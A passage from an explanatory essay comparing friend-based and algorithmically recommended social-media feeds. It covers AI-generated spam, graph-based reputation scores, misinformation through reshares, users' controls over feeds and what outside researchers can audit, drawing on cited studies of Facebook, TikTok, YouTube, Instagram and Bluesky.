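Replies are the likely explanation. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue. X gives replies a lot of weight, so its system may then show them more posts to argue with. The evidence for this part is thin, because it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and the researchers say others still need to test the cause.

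People's values don't always match what they want to see, since someone can care about kindness and still enjoy an argument. Even so, X's ranking, like Facebook's in the audit of race, seems to have failed to use some of the information in people's own choices.

Northwestern University (2026) described an experiment that suggests a better way to test feeds. Researchers compared an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to extreme users and toxic posts. They analysed roughly 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed cut exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. The experiment did not compare friends' posts with recommended ones, but researchers could use the same method to do so. They could show some people mostly friends' posts and others mostly recommendations, and ask both groups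 each week how close they felt to the people they knew.

### Using an app and wishing it did not exist

Even a free and careful decision to use an app doesn't prove that the app makes someone better off. Suppose a student would want $40 to leave Instagram while all her friends stayed on it, because she would miss their plans and jokes. Instagram is then worth $40 to her by a standard economic measure. But suppose she would also pay $15 to live in a world where nobody had Instagram. Compared with that world, she is $15 worse off with the app, but she keeps using it because leaving alone would make her $55 worse off.

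In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested for this pattern in experiments that gave college students financial incentives to reveal how much they valued TikTok and Instagram. Both apps made students better off by the standard measure, but worse off when the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use an app while others do. In an earlier version (2023), they reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

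This weakens the court's inference from use to preference, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with more posts from friends. The student stays on Instagram partly to avoid being left out, and a feed full of her friends' parties could make her feel more left out. The result for TikTok is more surprising, since its users spend so little time in the tab for friends. One possible reason is that students talk about the same videos, and anyone who hasn't seen them is left out. College students may also feel this pressure more than other people.

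### What private messages replaced

Friends still share their news, but in private messages instead of the feed. If Ana's cousin sends a baby photo to the family chat, Ana sees it sooner than she would have on Facebook, and she doesn't depend on a ranking formula to show it to her.

Strangers' videos can help friendships too. The court described a new habit of scrolling through recommended posts and sending the good ones to a friend. When Ana sent her brother a video about old tools, it gave them something to talk about, much as a relative's post might have. Some of the time people spend on recommended videos therefore has a social use.

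Messages work best for people who already talk to each other, because the sender has to think of the recipient first. An old classmate who is moving to Ana's city might announce it in a feed post but would have no reason to message Ana after eight years without speaking. If Ana never sees the post, she doesn't know she has missed anything, so she is unlikely to mention it in a survey or spend less time on Facebook.

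Ana is most likely to lose touch in this way with the old acquaintances whose posts the court considered dull. The court was probably right about most of those posts. But keeping such people in a feed is valuable because a few of their posts matter a great deal, and neither Ana nor Facebook can easily tell in advance which ones.

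## Who vouches for a post and who gets an audience

If an old classmate posts that a landlord in Ana's city keeps tenants' deposits, Ana can judge the claim partly by what she knows of the classmate, such as whether he is careful or has often fallen for hoaxes. If the same claim comes in a recommended video from a stranger, she has little besides the video to judge it by.

### What a friend risks

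People who pass a post on to friends risk a little of their reputation. Suppose Ana's cousin reshares a false report that the local school is closing. Ana can ask where it came from, correct it in front of everyone who saw it, and take her cousin's next alarming post less seriously. If this keeps happening, Ana can unfollow her. At the next family party, the cousin will meet many of the people who saw her post, so she has some reason to check before she shares.

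Ana has no such influence over the maker of a recommended video. She can swipe past it or mark it "not interested", but this mainly changes what a model predicts about her. The maker loses one viewer out of perhaps a million and never learns why. Ana's complaint is with the platform, because it picked the video.

Friends often vouch for things they haven't looked at. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links and found that about 75% of forwarded links were shared without being clicked. Some of those people may have read the article elsewhere, but a reshare often means only that the headline sounded right to the person sharing it.

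Long chains of reshares make the problem worse. Ana's cousin may assume that the colleague who sent her the report had read it, and the colleague may have assumed the same about someone else. Everyone in the chain answers to their own friends, but nobody may have checked the report.

### Why spammers need followers

In a purely friend-based feed, a new account has no audience. Its owner has to persuade people to follow it or reshare its posts, and has to start over if the platform bans it. Posting more often helps very little, because a hundred videos a day go to the same few followers, who will probably unfollow the account.

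A feed that tries out new posts on strangers gives spammers much better odds. Suppose one video in 500 catches on, whoever makes it. The baker posts one a week and has about a 10% chance of a hit in a year. Someone who uses AI to post 100 a day can expect a hit every five days. The news site 404 Media calls this a brute-force attack on the algorithm. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) compares it to trying every combination of a lock. The spammer risks almost nothing when a post fails, since an account with no followers has none to lose.

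Spammers also attacked friend-based feeds, often by creating thousands of fake accounts to follow their real ones. A platform that relies on followers therefore needs a way to tell real followers from fake ones.

### Reputation scores built from ties

A graph-based reputation score depends on who follows an account as well as how many followers it has. The best-known example is PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them. The code Twitter published in 2023 included a version that scores users, called Tweepcred.

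In the basic method, each account divides its own score equally among the accounts it follows:

Score = 0.15 × starting trust + 0.85 × sum of (each follower's score ÷ number of accounts that follower follows)

If a local newspaper has a score of 60 and follows 100 accounts, including the baker's, its follow adds 0.85 × 60 ÷ 100 = 0.51 to the baker's score. A fake account with a starting trust of 1 and no followers has a score of 0.15. If it follows only the spammer, it adds 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to the spammer's score. Four such accounts add as much as the newspaper's follow, and a thousand add 250 times as much.

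Engineers can close this loophole by giving starting trust only to accounts they have already checked. Fake accounts then start at zero and have no trust to pass on, however many the spammer creates. To earn a score, the spammer needs follows from accounts that real people trust, and those follows are much harder to fake.

The defence fails if real people follow back anyone who follows them, or if the spammer steals an account that already has real followers. It also holds back honest newcomers, who have no score until someone with a score follows them.

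A platform can keep using such scores after it starts recommending strangers' posts, for example to exclude low-scoring accounts from recommendations. But the scores depend on people continuing to follow accounts they value, and people have less reason to do that if the feed is entertaining without any follows, as TikTok's is.

### AI-generated images on Facebook

*How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) describes the best-documented case of spammers exploiting a feed during this change. DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images, often of log cabins, children or wood carvings. An image of a kitchen, from a former cooking Page, was one of Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views and 1.9 million interactions.

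Many of the captions lied about who had made something. A common one was "Made it with my own hands", which appeared even on a picture of Jesus as a crab that drew 209,000 reactions. Commenters congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. Some Pages sent people to websites full of advertising, while others tried to sell products that didn't exist or to collect personal details.

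Facebook showed these images to people who followed none of the Pages, including two colleagues of DiResta and Goldstein who saw such images before looking into the subject. The researchers suspect that recommendations drove part of the engagement, and note that unconnected posts had grown to 24% of feed views by the third quarter of 2023. They could not measure how many of the kitchen image's 40 million views came from people who did not follow the Page.

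The Pages did have followers, however, with a median of 81,000. Of the 125 Pages, 50 had changed their names, often after covering an entirely different subject. One called "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. The band's booking agent said that someone had hacked the Page. Its name changed on 29 December 2023, and it began posting AI-generated images. Within about a week it had gained over 300,000 followers. Its second post under the new name received more than 32,000 likes.

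The spammers who stole a band's Page must have valued its followers and history. They seem to have used followings and recommendations together, since a large follower count, even a fake one, makes a Page look credible to strangers. The Pages therefore show that recommendations can carry a spammer's posts well beyond the people who chose to follow, but not how far a Page could have got without any followers.

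The sample cannot show how common such Pages were. In an earlier draft, DiResta and Goldstein said they found Pages by searching for repeated captions, tracing links between Pages, following up users' complaints and watching their own feeds. They identified AI images partly by mistakes such as extra hands, so they probably missed more careful operators. Meta told them in April 2024 that it had acted against Pages engaged in inauthentic behaviour and had demoted the clickbait sites.

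### AI-generated videos since 2025

In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #history, in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI-generated imagery. Over 80% of these TikTok posts came from accounts that specialised in producing and posting such material automatically, and only about half of these TikTok posts were labelled as AI-made. Instagram's results had far fewer posts with AI-generated imagery, just 13.

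The researchers chose search results because a feed depends heavily on what each user has watched. The figure of a quarter is therefore not an estimate for TikTok's For You page, where people who linger on AI videos are likely to see more of them than people who skip them.

Kapwing, a video-editing software company, tested a feed by opening a new YouTube account and recording the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. AI had generated 104 of them, or 21%, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* ("slop" is low-effort, mass-produced AI content). None of the first 16 videos was AI-generated, but the share then climbed steadily. Kapwing noted that only Google could say whether the algorithm favoured these videos or people were simply uploading many of them.

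Search Engine Journal's *YouTube's AI Slop Problem and How Marketers Can Compete* presents the result from one account as the share of Shorts that YouTube recommends to new users. One account is too little evidence for that, especially since the share kept changing as viewing continued.

The same article reports a broader Kapwing study of 15,000 trending YouTube channels, which found 278 that posted nothing but AI slop. As of October 2025, those channels had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers in total, an average of almost 800,000 subscribers each. Some of those subscribers may be fake, and one person can subscribe to several channels. But if most are genuine, millions of people have chosen to follow this material, and requiring creators to have followers would no longer keep it out.

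People can also enjoy AI videos without being fooled by them. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes an AI-generated video, with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat. Viewers don't need a friend to vouch for a story they can tell is fictional. Having no one answerable for a video matters much more when it promotes a health supplement or shows a disaster that never happened.

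### What platforms did about it

YouTube updated its guidelines on 15 July 2025 to better identify "mass-produced and repetitious content". In January 2026 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to tackle AI slop by building on its systems for detecting spam and clickbait. YouTube also encourages people to make videos with AI. Mohan reported that over a million channels had used AI tools in December, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI 'Slop' in BBC* (2026).

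Li and Banks describe varied responses from other platforms. Pinterest introduced tools for filtering out AI-generated content, and TikTok expanded its automatic labelling. Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, said the platform treats such content the same as content made by people. Under that approach, Facebook shows slop to anyone whose behaviour suggests an interest in it.

Labels replace only part of what a friend's judgement provided. Ana can learn from a label that the kitchen in a picture doesn't exist, but not who posted it or whether the cabin plans for sale in the comments are a fraud. Measures against mass production come closer to restoring the old obstacle for spammers, because they make it riskier to post a hundred videos in the hope that one succeeds.

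### Falsehoods from friends

Friends did not reliably filter out false posts. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) traced about a billion posts that American adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. People reshared about 12 million of them at least 100 times, and fact-checkers had rated roughly 114,000 of those false. Ordinary users, rather than Pages or Groups, started 89% of the false ones.

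The false posts spread more slowly than others and through longer chains from person to person. They averaged 682 reshares, compared with 919 for all posts in this group. Supporting data from a panel of users suggest that less than 1% of users produced most of the falsehoods, so the typical user was probably not much to blame. But the posts reached millions of people because many others reshared them under their own names.

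Facebook's penalties probably explain much of this pattern. A Page lost visibility after two false posts in 90 days, and a Group after three, but most posts by individual users escaped this policy. González-Bailón and her co-authors call this an enforcement gap. Because the penalties gave Pages a reason to be careful that users didn't have, the data can't show whether friends are naturally worse than Pages at judging truth. However, false posts still spread widely in the data, so the risk of embarrassment in front of friends was not enough to prevent this.

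The figures also depend on which posts fact-checkers examined, and most posts in the data had no rating. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* reports that relatively little of what average users saw in their feeds came from Pages, groups and websites that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a minority of users accounted for much of the exposure.

### Facebook without reshares

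During the 2020 election, Meta and outside academics tested what reshares added to the feed. They randomly chose a group from a pool of 193,880 consenting American adults and, for three months, removed every post reshared by friends, Groups or Pages from that group's feeds.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues found in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) that people whose Facebook feeds had no reshares saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. These participants also clicked and reacted less. By the end, they knew less about the news, although it is uncertain whether this would hold for all Facebook users. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

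Friends' reshares had therefore been spreading both reliable and unreliable news, and people saw less of both when reshares were removed. This is a reason to doubt that a feed becomes more informative simply because friends no longer choose what to pass on.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that removing reshares also cut friends' share of the feed by an average of 10 percentage points, while the share from Groups rose by 8 and the share from Pages by 2. Participants already used Facebook more than most people. Those with reshares spent 73% more time there than the average American user, and those without spent 64% more, so removing reshares cut their time by only about 5%.

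The experiment replaced reshares mostly with posts from Groups people had joined. González-Bailón and colleagues describe Facebook's feed at the time as limited to posts that came through a user's own connections. A feed that replaced reshares with strangers' videos could have had quite different effects on what people learned.

Facebook was also changing how far shared posts travelled. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) analysed 130,448 widely circulated links from 2017 to 2022. Links with more shares reliably got more views, but among links with the same number of shares, those from sources that followed professional journalistic standards got more. This advantage grew sharply during Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election. Reshares may therefore have spread unreliable news less widely in late 2020 than they would have in an ordinary year. Even then,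 a friend's decision to share a post was only one of the things that determined how many people saw it.

### Who gets seen

Requiring followers also disadvantages people who have few. In 2020 an ordinary Facebook user could have at most 5,000 friends, while CNN's Page has about 40 million followers, or 8,000 times as many. Pages published more than half of the 12 million posts that were reshared at least 100 times.

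A recommendation system can help the baker compete with CNN for attention, or it can concentrate attention even further. A simulation by Morini and colleagues shows how much this depends on the ranking rule. Its artificial users reacted to posts at random. Their ties were mutual and never changed, and a few users had far more ties than the rest, as on real networks. Posts could appear in feeds for 36 hours, and users could not reshare them.

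The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every creator appears in feeds equally often and close to 1 if one creator gets nearly all the exposure. In the last two rows of the table, the feed reserved some places for accounts the user follows.

| How the feed ranked posts | Inequality between creators | Creators shown at least once | Posts shown at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
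| Whole network, newest first | 0.32 | 99.6% | 38.5% |
| Whole network, most popular first | 0.85 | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| Whole network, liked by similar users | 0.26 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | 0.37 | Nearly 100% | 93.1% |
| Followed accounts favoured, most popular first | 0.73 | Nearly 100% | 74.3% |

Ranking by popularity produced great inequality in both kinds of feed, but having many ties helped creators only when the feed favoured followed accounts. In that kind of feed, the 5% of creators with the most ties gained most. The share of users who saw their posts was up to about 40 percentage points higher than in a feed that also favoured followed accounts but showed the newest posts first.

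The gap between 0.85 and 0.73 is less reliable than it appears in the table. It narrowed in larger simulated networks. In longer runs on networks with a few very well-connected users, the order reversed because the feed that ignored ties eventually showed posts from more creators.

The third row probably overstates how widely real recommendation systems spread attention. Matching people with similar users spread attention widely here because reactions were random, so no post stayed better liked than the others for long. Morini and colleagues point out that studies of systems trained on real behaviour have found that the same method can favour posts that are already popular.

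Measurements from a real feed are scarcer. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports a 2024 audit of X that used 1,120 accounts and compared each account's For You feed with its chronological Following feed. Most types of content were significantly more common in For You, but "high-reach" content was not. This is some evidence against the idea that recommendations automatically favour what is already widely seen. But a Following feed is full of accounts that people have already chosen to follow, so a For You feed with the same share of high-reach content would still give prominent accounts a much larger audience than the baker. X has also replaced its system since then.

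### What a following is worth

The baker's 200 followers once gave him a small but fairly steady audience. If they each saw 30% of the posts in their feeds, as Instagram reported for its users in 2016, about 60 of them would see a typical video. He could reach more people by gaining followers, and he would keep most of his followers even if one week's loaf was dull.

A purely algorithmic feed picks a new audience for every video. Narayanan calls this perhaps the biggest effect of the move to such feeds, because creators have less control over their reach. If the platform gives less weight to one kind of video, a creator who makes only that kind can lose most of their audience at once.

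Narayanan cites 2022 data on how uneven an account's results can be:

| | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an account's views that go to its top 20% of videos | 76% | 73% |
| Views of its most popular video compared with its median video, on average | 64 times | 40 times |

If the baker posted ten videos on TikTok and got 10,000 views in total, this pattern would give 7,600 views to two of them and an average of 300 to each of the other eight. Even the weaker videos could do better than they would have among his 200 followers. But he could no longer predict which video will do well, which matters most if he needs to earn a steady income or tell regular customers that the shop is closed on Monday.

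Friend-based reach was not very predictable either. Narayanan describes a 2016 study that tried to predict how many retweets a tweet would get. The best model explained no more than half of the variation, and it was hardly better than one that used only information about the author, including follower count and past results. A large following was therefore an advantage on Twitter, but it did little to predict which of an author's tweets would spread.

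A following still has some value on most platforms. X, for example, ranks strangers' posts lower, so the baker's followers are somewhat more likely to see his videos than other people with the same tastes. But the rewards for reaching strangers are large. TikTok's payments to creators require at least 100,000 views in the previous 30 days, according to Li and Banks. If only the baker's 200 followers watched his videos, each would have to watch 500 times in that period for him to qualify.

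These incentives push honest creators towards the methods of spammers. If each video succeeds or fails on its own, ten quick videos will on average produce more hits than one careful one, unless the careful one is ten times as likely to catch on. AI tools make the quick ones even easier to produce. Li and Banks argue that people whose income depends on being seen may not be able to afford to refuse these methods, even if they despise the same sort of content in their own feeds.

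## What users can see and change in their feeds

Users can try to remove content they are tired of, such as AI slop or bread videos. Their options depend on whether the feed draws on accounts they chose or on a profile that a model inferred.

Users can open their list of friends and followed accounts at any time, recognise the names on it, and remove one without affecting the others. In a chronological feed, they also know that removing an account will stop its own posts from appearing and leave everything else the same.

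A user's inferred profile is largely a long list of unlabelled numbers. It changes as she watches and skips videos, including when she leaves one playing while she answers the door. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study of how people shape their recommendations, identified nine ways people deliberately steer a feed through ordinary behaviour, and 13 kinds of behaviour that can act as feedback without the user intending it.

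### Giving up bread

Suppose Ana's doctor tells her to stop eating wheat, and she would rather not see bread for a while. In a chronological feed of accounts she follows, she would do the following:

1. She looks through her list and finds the bakery on her street and two home bakers.
2. She unfollows all three, and their posts are gone the next time she opens the app.
3. Her cousin still posts a loaf now and then. Ana can put up with it or mute her cousin, but muting would also hide the baby photos.

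The third step is awkward because people post about more than one subject. In a feed that infers her interests, and has only the older controls, Ana has more to do and less idea of the result:

1. She finds no entry for bread to delete, so she starts swiping past bread videos.
2. She marks the ones that keep coming as "Not interested". On TikTok, she first has to find the button, which is in the Share menu or appears when she holds a finger on the video.
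3. On Meta's apps, she can hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain the word "bread", one of the options in Meta's *User Control*. A video captioned "Sunday bake" would still get through.
4. She waits to see what happens. If she pauses over a loaf because it looks delicious, the pause may count as interest.
5. If all this fails, she can snooze suggested posts in her feed for 30 days, which removes the axe videos too.

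The earlier example of an embedding with two numbers, one for handicrafts and one for food, shows how a correction can remove the wrong posts. Ana's list was (0.8, 0.6) and the loaf video's was (0.5, 0.7), which gave a match of 0.82. If her complaints about bread cut her food number to 0.2, the loaf's match falls to 0.54, but the match for a wheat-free soup recipe, at (0.1, 0.9), falls further, from 0.62 to 0.26. Ana loses the recipes she now needs but still sees the bread, because baking is also a handicraft. Real embeddings can separate bread from soup much better, but Ana still can't see what else her complaints remove.

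### Whether the buttons work

The best-known test of such buttons is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave them a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommendation. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, chosen at random. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones, and compared the results with those of a control group.

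*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used audit accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or religious topics, then used a single method 40 times to try to remove the topic from its home page. The table shows both sets of results, with Mozilla's percentages as Engadget reported them.

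| Button | Mozilla: unwanted recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the home page |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike, on a video already watched | 12% (any dislike) | 45% |

"Not interested" ranked last in Mozilla's study and first in the audit. The two studies used different measures, but the button was also used differently in each. The audit accounts repeatedly rejected one topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and, as Liu and colleagues point out, may have kept watching similar videos. The button probably works well for people who use it persistently and consistently but does little for those who press it occasionally.

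Even the persistent accounts cleared the topic only from the home page. No method significantly reduced it among the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a playing video.

After the accounts used YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option, at most 2% of their home-page recommendations came from the channels they had rejected, but 16–24% came from other channels on the same topic. A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers.

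*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of TikTok, gave a more encouraging answer. The researchers worked out how to copy an audit account's viewing history to new accounts. Because the copies started with the same viewing history, the researchers could compare what happened when each one behaved differently.

In a first test, researchers trained an account on cooking videos and made six copies of it. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for accounts with no history. At that rate, each copy using "Not interested" had to mark only about ten videos.

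The main experiment had 15 runs, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" beat skipping by a statistically significant margin in ten of them. The researchers then had some of the copied accounts start watching the unwanted topic again, while others continued to reject it. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs if the account had only skipped it, and in five if the account had used "Not interested".

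Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. If Ana starts watching cooking videos again, a feed that brings the topic back may be giving her what she wants. For someone trying to stop betting, a relapse is a hazard, although betting came back less often than the other topics (in two of five runs after skipping and one of five after using the button). By contrast, if that person unfollows a betting account in a chronological feed, its posts stay away until they follow it again, however many betting videos they watch elsewhere.

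These accounts each had one interest and rejected it at every opportunity, which few people would do. One participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* used "Not interested" less over time because it removed closely related posts but left loosely related ones. Audit results also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments after three years and got significantly different results. It also found signs that TikTok may ignore the likes and follows of some audit accounts, so tests of this kind could misjudge how the app treats real people.

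### Instagram's editable list of interests

Instagram has since given users a profile they can read, called Your Algorithm. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram began testing it in October 2025, launched it for Reels in December, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a feature that opens with an AI-written summary of the topics Instagram infers a user likes. Users can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one. A recommended post may carry a label, such as "From Running", naming the interest it came from. Because Ana could ask for less bread and add wheat-free cooking, the list resembles a follow list much more than an embedding does.

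*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the list and reports Meta's tests of it. The system stores a user's own changes separately from the model's guesses, and later guesses can't overwrite them. This improves on Facebook's "Show less" button, which Meta acknowledges changes the ranking of similar posts only temporarily.

When 393 users reviewed the interests on their lists, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed but weren't interested in. Treating viewing as interest is also what makes viewing time a poor guide to what people want.

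The list of interests users see can be accurate but incomplete, because it is a selection from a longer list that also leaves a lot out. In one evaluation, the system could match only 54.4% of the items in people's histories to any interest it had kept. Ana can therefore check whether Instagram is right about her interest in bread, but she can't see everything that influences her feed.

Meta also measured how often people see videos that match an interest they have added. On average, users who went on to watch more than ten videos saw at least one match later the same day for 79.6% of their new interests. In a randomised experiment, switching off all the systems that serve added interests lowered the rate by 33.5 percentage points. The difference between the two figures suggests that about 46% of new interests would have been matched without those systems, though Meta measured the two slightly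 differently.

There is less evidence on removing a topic, which is what Ana wants to do. Guo and colleagues tested an extra step that moves videos similar to a removed topic further down the feed. The share of removed topics that reappeared was 11.8% lower than with the existing filter alone on the same day, and 24% lower after four weeks. Some removed topics evidently still came back, but the number can't be calculated from these relative figures.

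People liked 11.55% of the requested videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they spent 10% less time on each requested video and skipped slightly more of them. The comparison was not randomised, so the videos themselves may explain the difference. Still, it suggests that a platform could lose viewing time by giving people what they ask for, and would need some other reason to do so.

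The outside evidence is more limited. A reporter who tried the feature for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2026) was surprised by how quickly it seemed to respond to a request for snowboarding, though it labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. The reporter also noted that users can't ask for fewer ads.

Facebook introduced a similar feature for its main feed and Reels in October 2026. Users can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot in plain language what they like, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested". Ana could type that she wants wheat-free soup and no bread, a distinction she can't make with a follow list or a single button. Facebook promises that recommendations will update in real time. Meta's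 published figures on how well such requests work come from Instagram, so they don't show how well Facebook's version works.

Both features are built around topics, but Ana's interest in her cousin's baby is an interest in a person. Meta has separate controls for people, such as a feed of favourite accounts and a tab for friends.

### Choosing a feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users choose who selects the posts they see. Since 2023, anyone has been able to write rules for a custom feed and publish it for others to use. A gardening feed might collect every post that contains certain words or emoji. Users can switch between as many feeds as they like.

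A Bluesky user who no longer wants to see posts about bread can drop a baking feed at once. If the posts appear in a general cooking feed that she otherwise enjoys, she has to build her own version or persuade the feed's creator to exclude them. Bluesky has no direct way to send comments through a feed, so she would have to reply to a pinned post or find the creator elsewhere.

In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and analysed 88,302 custom feeds. They used a feed's likes as a stand-in for its subscribers. About 44% of the feeds had no likes, the median among the rest was three, and only 121 had more than 1,000. In 78.8% of all the feeds, nobody had liked both the feed and one of its recent posts.

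Volunteers do nearly all the work of running custom feeds on Bluesky. Some set up a feed and leave it alone, while others welcome newcomers, remove spam and settle disputes. One creator had sent thousands of messages telling people about custom feeds, because Bluesky does so little to help users find them. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds said donations no longer covered server costs. By contrast, the creator of a popular news feed estimated earning $2,000–3,000 from advertising in a year and gave away about half.

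Most of the feed creators Zhou and colleagues interviewed used simple keyword rules, which are far easier to inspect than an embedding. But some didn't fully understand the filters they had written and avoided changing them. Bluesky's own Discover feed has also had the advantage of detailed data on what people click and view, though the company has begun to share such data with feed creators.

As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Although For You relies on inferred interest, its users chose it from among thousands of feeds and can switch to another whenever they want.

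### Most people leave their settings alone

In a survey by Liu and colleagues, weighted to represent adult YouTube users in the United States, 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Among those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it, so publicizing the button better might lead more people to use it.

In a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, the median user watched 4,623 videos, but only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any video, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025). Some of the others may have had nothing to complain about. But most of the people interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) said they did nothing about their recommendations, and one blamed laziness.

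Instagram users can switch to a chronological feed, and European Union law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but these options help only people who find and use them.

People neglect their follow lists too, as stale friend lists on Facebook show, and some follows began as a platform's suggestions. A list that Ana could edit but hasn't touched for eight years gives her little control in practice. An inferred profile updates without any effort from her. If she stops watching bread videos, she will probably see fewer of them, whereas the bakery's posts will keep coming until she unfollows it. For someone who never opens a settings menu, inference may well produce the better feed.

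People may badly need a control they rarely use. Someone trying to give up gambling might remove only one topic from their feed in ten years, but would need it to stay removed even after a relapse.

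## What outside researchers can check

If someone trying to give up gambling keeps seeing betting videos, it matters whether thousands of others do too. The platform can count them from its own records. How well anyone else can count them depends largely on what information the feed uses to choose posts.

### Rebuilding a feed from public records

Suppose Ana uses Bluesky's default feed, which is chronological. Bluesky stores each user's follows, posts, reposts and likes in a public repository. To work out what Ana could have seen at six o'clock last Tuesday, a researcher would list the accounts she followed then, collect everything they had posted or reposted, and sort it by time. If twelve items were newer than the baker's loaf video, the video was thirteenth in her feed. The researcher wouldn't know whether Ana scrolled that far, but if she liked the fifteenth item three minutes later,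 she probably did.

Nobody outside the company can reconstruct a user's feed when it is built on inferred interest. They would need to know how long the user had watched each video, what the model had learned from everyone else, and which posts were available to show when the user opened the app. The platform keeps this private. A list of the accounts the user follows isn't enough, because two people who follow the same accounts can get very different feeds.

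In *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*, Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026) used Bluesky's public records to measure how much of what people responded to could have reached them through accounts they followed. They analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023. For each interaction, they checked whom the user followed at the time.

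| Link between the user and the post | Interactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user already followed the author | 107.8 million | 62.3% |
| An account the user followed had already reposted or quoted the post | 21.2 million | 12.2% |
| The user followed someone who followed the author | 31.7 million | 18.3% |
| None of these | 12.5 million | 7.2% |

The first two rows add up to 74.5%, so people could have received about three-quarters of the posts they responded to from accounts they followed. The follow graph was also a good predictor of the rest. Overall, 80.6% of interactions were with authors the user followed or authors followed by someone the user followed. If the accounts had been connected at random, with each keeping about the same number of follows and followers, the figure would have been 22.4%.

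The records show only how people could have reached a post. If an account Ana follows reposted the loaf video, she may still have found it through search or a custom feed. The records also contain only actions, so they leave out posts that people read without responding. The first row includes people's interactions with their own posts. Bluesky was young in 2023, so the shares may be different now.

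### Facebook was never this open

Comparing Bluesky with TikTok exaggerates what outsiders lost on Facebook. Facebook's friend graph was always mostly private, and many posts were visible only to friends, so a researcher could not have collected all the posts available to Ana. Even a complete collection would not have shown which ones the algorithm picked.

Before Facebook added recommendations, Ana herself could list nearly all the people, Pages and groups whose posts or reshares might appear in her feed. Those sources limited what the feed could contain, though they didn't determine which posts she saw. She can't make such a list now that Facebook also draws on a large pool of public posts.

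Outside researchers lost much more on Twitter, where most follows were public and the feed was chronological until 2016. They can still rebuild a chronological feed there if they can get the data, but they can't rebuild the recommended feed.

Outside researchers can inspect some feeds that don't rely on social ties. Reddit's r/popular is a ranked feed of trending posts that anyone can view, and *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) recorded it for 11 months without any audit accounts. Personalisation based on private behaviour is therefore a greater obstacle for outsiders than recommendation itself.

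### Audit accounts

Researchers who can't rebuild a feed can open their own account and record what the platform shows it. In the basic design, they create two accounts with the same settings and use them identically except in one respect, such as watching food videos to the end. If the feeds then differ by more than chance would explain, that one difference in use is probably the cause.

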